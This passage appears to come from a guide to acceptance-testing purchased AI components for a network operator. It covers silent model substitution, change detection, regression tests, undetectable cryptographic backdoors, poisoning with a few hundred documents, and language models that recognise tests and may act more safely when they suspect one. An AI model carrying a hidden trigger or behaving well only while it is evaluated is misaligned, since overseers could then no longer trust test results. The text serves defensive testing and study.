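A component can also change while everything around it stays the same. The assistant's vendor may switch to a newer model, and the operator may notice only when the drafts begin to read differently. Even a component that never changes can contain behaviour that the acceptance test could not have triggered.

### What can change behind the same name

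If the image model runs on the operator's own server, changes are easy to detect. A program calculates a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if any part of the file does, and compares it with the hash recorded at acceptance. The operator should also check the settings this way, since a new confidence threshold can change which photographs the model flags.

The assistant runs on other companies' servers, so the operator has no model file to check. The developer can update the model. The vendor can rewrite the system instructions, the text that its software sends with every work order. The company that hosts the model can compress it by storing its learned numbers less precisely, which cuts costs and usually changes the answers a little. A reseller can substitute a cheaper model under the same name.

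Some changes are accidents. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one Claude model. In the same year, altered system instructions reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these and a bad update for the third, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025).

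### Comparing drafts from two dates

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use what statisticians call a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of answers plausibly come from the same source. One set comes from the service today. The other can come from a trusted copy of the model or from the same service at an earlier date. The operator has no copy of the assistant's model, so it would use drafts saved at acceptance:

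1. On acceptance day, the operator picks 25 work orders, has the assistant draft each one ten times and saves the 250 drafts.
2. Later, it submits the same orders ten times each with the same settings.
3. A program takes every pair of drafts of the same order and counts the positions, among the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), where both drafts have the same token.
4. The program averages these counts and calculates a distance:

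distance = average for two old drafts + average for two new drafts − 2 × average for one old and one new

Suppose the three averages are 20, 21 and 17. The distance is 20 + 21 − 34 = 7. If nothing had changed, the averages would be about equal and the distance close to zero.

To test whether chance could explain a distance of 7, the program shuffles the 500 drafts, splits them into two equal groups and recalculates the distance, repeating this 1,000 times. If only four shuffles give a distance of 7 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and the operator can be fairly sure that something has changed.

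Counting matches by position is crude, since one extra word near the start shifts everything after it, but it needed fewer samples than the alternatives Gao and colleagues tried. In laboratory trials on five open models that they had compressed or watermarked, the test had a median detection rate of 77% with ten answers per prompt. It always detected a swap to an unrelated model, but it detected swaps between some closely related Llama models only about three-quarters of the time.

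### What audits of purchased services found

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's open Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published model. One company's version of a small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The test couldn't show why the answers differed. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, though the team says it didn't share the results with any provider before publication.

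Later audits have examined resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested unofficial resellers, which offer cheap access to well-known models in countries where the developers don't sell them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. *KBF* (2026) checked resellers with factual questions near the limit of what each model can answer. On seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, the cheaper version failed the check on five platforms and the more expensive version failed on one.

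In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) identified models by their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound". Forty answers were enough to pick the right model out of 94 about 92.5% of the time.

| Audit | Services | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 offering open Llama models | 11 differed from the published model |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 from three unofficial resellers | 11 failed an identity check |
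| *KBF* | 28 from six resellers | 7 differed from the reference |
| Parikh | 96 offering open models | 4 didn't match the model they claimed |

One of Parikh's four mismatches looks like a plain substitution. A service advertised as Llama 4 Maverick gave the same answers as Google's Gemma 4, identified itself as Gemma 4 in two of three replies, and billed for exactly as many tokens as Gemma 4 would use. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release but didn't address the token counts. Six days after Parikh reported the problem, the service was no longer listed. In another case, the service was probably running the right model with its reasoning switched off. The other two mismatches remain unexplained.

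The low count in the last row doesn't prove that vendors have become more honest, because Parikh's main test only identifies which known model an endpoint most resembles. When he compared each service with others offering the same model, 22 of the 96 differed, perhaps often because of their settings.

An established vendor is much less likely to cheat than an unofficial reseller, but it may buy the model from a third company, so the operator should ask who hosts the model. The operator should also ask for direct access to the model during testing, because an assistant that only turns work orders into maintenance requests won't answer a prompt like "Name a sound". Without that access, the operator can still run the two-sample test on the assistant's drafts.

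### How a changed model can escape the test

Compression is hard to detect from text alone. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained programs to distinguish compressed models' answers from those of the originals, but the programs did no better than guessing. Benchmark scores also hardly changed, with one large Llama model scoring 78.2% on a general knowledge test before compression and 77.8% after. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier almost perfectly detected two kinds of compression in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but not in one with eight billion.

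The operator may accept a change that does not affect the scores, as long as the component handles rare cases, such as a safety note in the last line, as well as before.

A provider can also send only some requests to the cheaper model. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from a compressed model, Gao's test did no better than chance. A dishonest provider could also recognise questions from a well-known benchmark and send only those to the real model. The operator's best defence is to test with ordinary work orders at ordinary times, so that the provider can't recognise the test.

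Tests for substituted models can also raise false alarms. In a comparison in *KBF*, Gao's test raised an alarm in 29 of 30 trials on honest services, because the system instructions, temperature or supporting documents differed from those in the reference. KBF's own method raised none, though its developers chose the trials. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* that small changes in settings could trigger their test, and they note that such a test can't show what caused a difference.

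This matters less to the operator than to someone trying to prove fraud, because the operator accepted the whole product, including its instructions, and should investigate if any part changes.

Special hardware offers stronger evidence. In a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, the chip produces a signed statement of which software and model it is running, and the customer compares that statement with the agreed version. Cai and colleagues measured how much this protection slowed a server handling 64 requests at once, and found that total output fell by less than 3%. However, the hosting company has to offer such hardware, and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

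### What constant checking costs

An operator that only needs to know whether something has changed can check cheaply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method that sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary between requests, so the program compares averages. Only 23% of the services on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, provided these probabilities.

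The later method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* does not need output probabilities. It first looks for very short prompts where two replies are almost tied at the lowest temperature. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so a reply that used to appear about half the time disappears.

The table shows the cost of running each test every hour for a year at GPT-4.1 prices. AUROC here measures how well a test tells slightly altered models from unaltered ones. The border-prompt figure comes from a later experiment with more models, so it isn't strictly comparable.

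| Test | Cost per year | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | $332 | 0.88 |
| Gao's two-sample test | $146 | 0.67 |
| Prompts with tied replies | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| Token probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |

Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints of purchased services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a service has about a 58% chance of changing at least once in a year. They found no suspected changes in the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When they asked four other companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't answer and two declined to give details, though one of the two that declined said it made changes regularly.

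The 2026 study found lasting changes in eight of 53 endpoints within 23 days. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the host had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters. The other changes in both studies were detected statistically and have no such confirmation.

The operator can use these methods to decide when to run a better test, which costs more because people have to judge the results. The methods themselves don't measure whether the operator's drafts have got worse.

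### A regression test for every update

An update can improve a model on average and still break things that used to work. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports this across several model families and finds no single warning sign for the cases that will get worse. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), where models judged search results, the small update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash was remarkably stable but still had a regression rate of 2.3%. At that rate, about a dozen of 500 work orders would be affected. Another wording of the task generally gave higher rates.

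*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of important cases and past failures. A program runs the set whenever the provider, model version, instructions, retrieval method or much of the document collection changes. For the network operator, a new equipment register would count as such a change.

The operator can make the test a condition of each update, provided the contract gives it notice and keeps the old version available. For the assistant, the procedure might look like this (the figures are illustrative):

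1. The vendor runs the new version alongside the old one, and the live queue stays on the old one.
2. The operator runs 60 saved cases, including every serious failure so far and the red team's successful attacks. The new version may not fail any case that the old one passes reliably.
3. Both versions draft requests for the same 500 recent work orders. The new version has to meet the original acceptance threshold.
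4. Planners read every case that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. One lost warning about a live circuit is enough to refuse the update.
5. If the update passes, the operator saves a new set of drafts as the reference for later two-sample tests.

Suppose the old version gets 450 of the 500 drafts right and the new one 460. The new version may have got 30 drafts right that the old one got wrong, and 20 wrong that the old one got right, but the totals would show only the net gain of 10. Some of the 20 may be random variation, so the operator should also run the old version twice. If 15 drafts that were right in its first run are wrong in its second, a count of 20 isn't alarming in itself, though the planners should still see what went wrong.

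*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual trial of this kind with several versions of Claude. Some versions returned empty data, added explanations where the instructions asked only for code, or answered in the wrong programming language. One version passed every test of a database function one day and failed a security check the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced infrastructure change may have caused this, but the trial had only one run a day, so randomness could also explain the difference.

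At ten minutes a draft, judging 500 drafts takes about 83 hours. Doing that every month would take about 1,000 hours a year, more than half of one planner's time, and judging the old version's drafts as well would double it. The operator could reserve the full test for new model versions and run only the 60 saved cases, which take about ten hours, after smaller changes or an alarm from the monitor. If the vendor updates its model every week, even the saved cases will take about ten hours a week, and the operator should ask for a version that stays fixed for several months.

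Updates to the image model take less work to check, because the operator can run both versions on last year's 200,000 photographs and review only those on which the versions disagree. At six seconds a photograph, each version needs about 14 days of computing time. If the versions disagree on 1,500 photographs, engineers need 25 hours to review them. The engineers might find 60 damaged insulators that only the new version flagged and 40 that only the old one did, a net gain of 20 a year. But the operator has to be sure that the vendor didn't train the new version on these photographs.

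### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

Comparing versions doesn't help if the first version already contained a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. An attacker chooses a trigger that won't turn up by accident, so the model behaves normally throughout the acceptance test.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can get an application approved by making tiny changes to it, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount.

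Their more general method uses digital signatures, which software makers use to prove that a file comes from them. The company adds a check that reverses the model's answer if certain small details of the input form a valid signature. In an insulator photograph, those details could be the last digits of the colour values, where nobody would notice a change. Someone with the key can easily make a valid signature, but anyone else would have to forge one.

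The proof assumes that forging digital signatures is infeasible, which online banking also relies on. If that assumption holds, a tester who can only submit photographs and read the answers cannot practically find even one photograph on which the altered model and the original differ. The method works on any classifier, including the insulator model.

A tester who can examine the model's inner workings might discover the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues give two further constructions that stay hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The company uses the agreed training method and data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient program can tell the result from an honestly trained model. An efficient program is one whose running time grows no faster than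 some fixed power of the problem's size.

These stronger proofs cover two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer, but not the deep networks that a vendor would use for photographs. The results are mathematical and don't involve a backdoor in any product on the market, but they mean that a clean scan can't prove a model free of backdoors.

Trying to disable a backdoor without finding it may also fail. Signature-based backdoors can survive further training. Adding random noise to each photograph may destroy the trigger, but the buyer has to know roughly how large the trigger is, and a company that expects the noise can design a stronger trigger.

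The operator can instead make triggers harder to deliver. Signing each photograph in the camera, as suggested earlier, protects the colour values, but it wouldn't stop someone from hanging a trigger on a tower or typing one into a work order.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

A backdoor can get into a model without the vendor's knowledge. Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the public web, where an attacker can publish documents that teach a model to react to a trigger.

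A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on poisoned data and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The number hardly depended on the size of the model or of its training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which gets harder as the datasets grow. If each document were 1,000 tokens long, 250 of them would make up about one millionth of the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model.

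In this laboratory experiment, the researchers put the documents into the data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a developer's filters. Leading commercial models are also probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, but the trend gives no reason to think that size alone protects them.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task. This is more relevant to the operator because the vendor may fine-tune the assistant on old work orders, and a contractor that writes 40 a week produces 250 in just over six weeks. The number needed to poison this assistant could be higher or lower, but the operator should at least know whose text goes into the training and have someone look for odd phrases that recur.

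### Detectors, provenance records and signed weights

Without access to the weights, a tester has to guess the trigger. If the trigger is three words in a fixed order from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities. At 1,000 attempts a second, trying them all would take about 32 years.

Detectors that examine the weights do better against ordinary backdoors. The one in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged every backdoor in the paper's own tests on three families of language models, including the 2019 model GPT-2. It sets its threshold by scoring models known to be clean. However, it wrongly flagged two clean models that the researchers trained with smaller adjustments at each step. The paper recommends a corrected score, but for one family the threshold is based on a single clean model. A vendor's training methods will differ in many more ways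 from those used for the detector's examples, so a buyer should expect uncertain results.

An independent laboratory could run such a detector on the image model. For the assistant, the vendor may not have the weights itself.

Provenance records list who trained a model, on what data, with what software, and who has altered it since. Signed weights carry the developer's digital signature, so a buyer can check that the file hasn't changed since the developer signed it. Both are worth demanding because they stop an outsider from replacing the model unnoticed during delivery and show investigators where to look if something goes wrong.

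A valid signature shows only where the file came from. A developer that trained on 250 poisoned documents without noticing will still sign the model, and a dishonest developer will sign a model it has backdoored itself. Records can be incomplete, and nobody can read billions of documents to check them. For a hosted model, the operator also needs the hardware check described earlier to know whether the host is using the signed file to answer its requests.

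### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. It can arise without anyone deliberately training it in, because the training data contains plenty of text about AI tests.

Recognition rates depend on how researchers measure them. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, who gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model carried out tasks with tools. *EvalDetectBench* adds that the wording of the question and the model that wrote the transcripts can affect the score.

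Commercial models also recognise some of the tests that they themselves take. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after each exchange whether it had been a test:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

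The newer model recognised tests far more often but mentioned them less. A buyer who searches the assistant's recorded reasoning for the word "test" could therefore wrongly conclude that it had not recognised one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple program could use the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each model. That method again needs access to the weights.

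Some laboratory evidence suggests that models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites an experiment in which researchers inserted or removed thoughts about being tested in a model's reasoning, which changed how often the model took covert actions. It also cites a comparison in which models that mentioned a test often behaved more safely. The comparison can't establish the cause, because a suspicious-looking scenario might prompt both the remark and the caution. The experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the thoughts directly.

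None of this shows that a purchased work-order assistant drafts more carefully during acceptance tests, and ordinary drafting tasks contain little that would prompt it to. The risk is greater in the attack tests, where a hidden instruction to send network details to a stranger looks like something a tester would write. The assistant might refuse that instruction during testing but obey a less obvious one after deployment.

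More realistic test cases should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. The operator can use real work orders with their usual typing errors, write planted attacks in the style of its contractors' emails, and avoid names like "Test Company" or a tower number that doesn't exist. It should submit the cases through the normal account, mixed with ordinary work. Shadow running is the most realistic option because all its inputs are real.

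The operator can check whether this has worked by asking the assistant, after each draft for both test and real orders, whether it thinks the order was a test. If the assistant suspects 45% of the test orders but only 5% of the real ones, it can tell them apart, and the operator should find out how. Similar rates, such as 45% and 43%, mean it is mostly guessing. Because a model may not answer truthfully, the operator should also submit some attacks in two versions, one obviously artificial and one realistic. If the assistant resists 99% of the artificial attacks but only 90% of the realistic ones, the operator should base the acceptance decision on the 90%.
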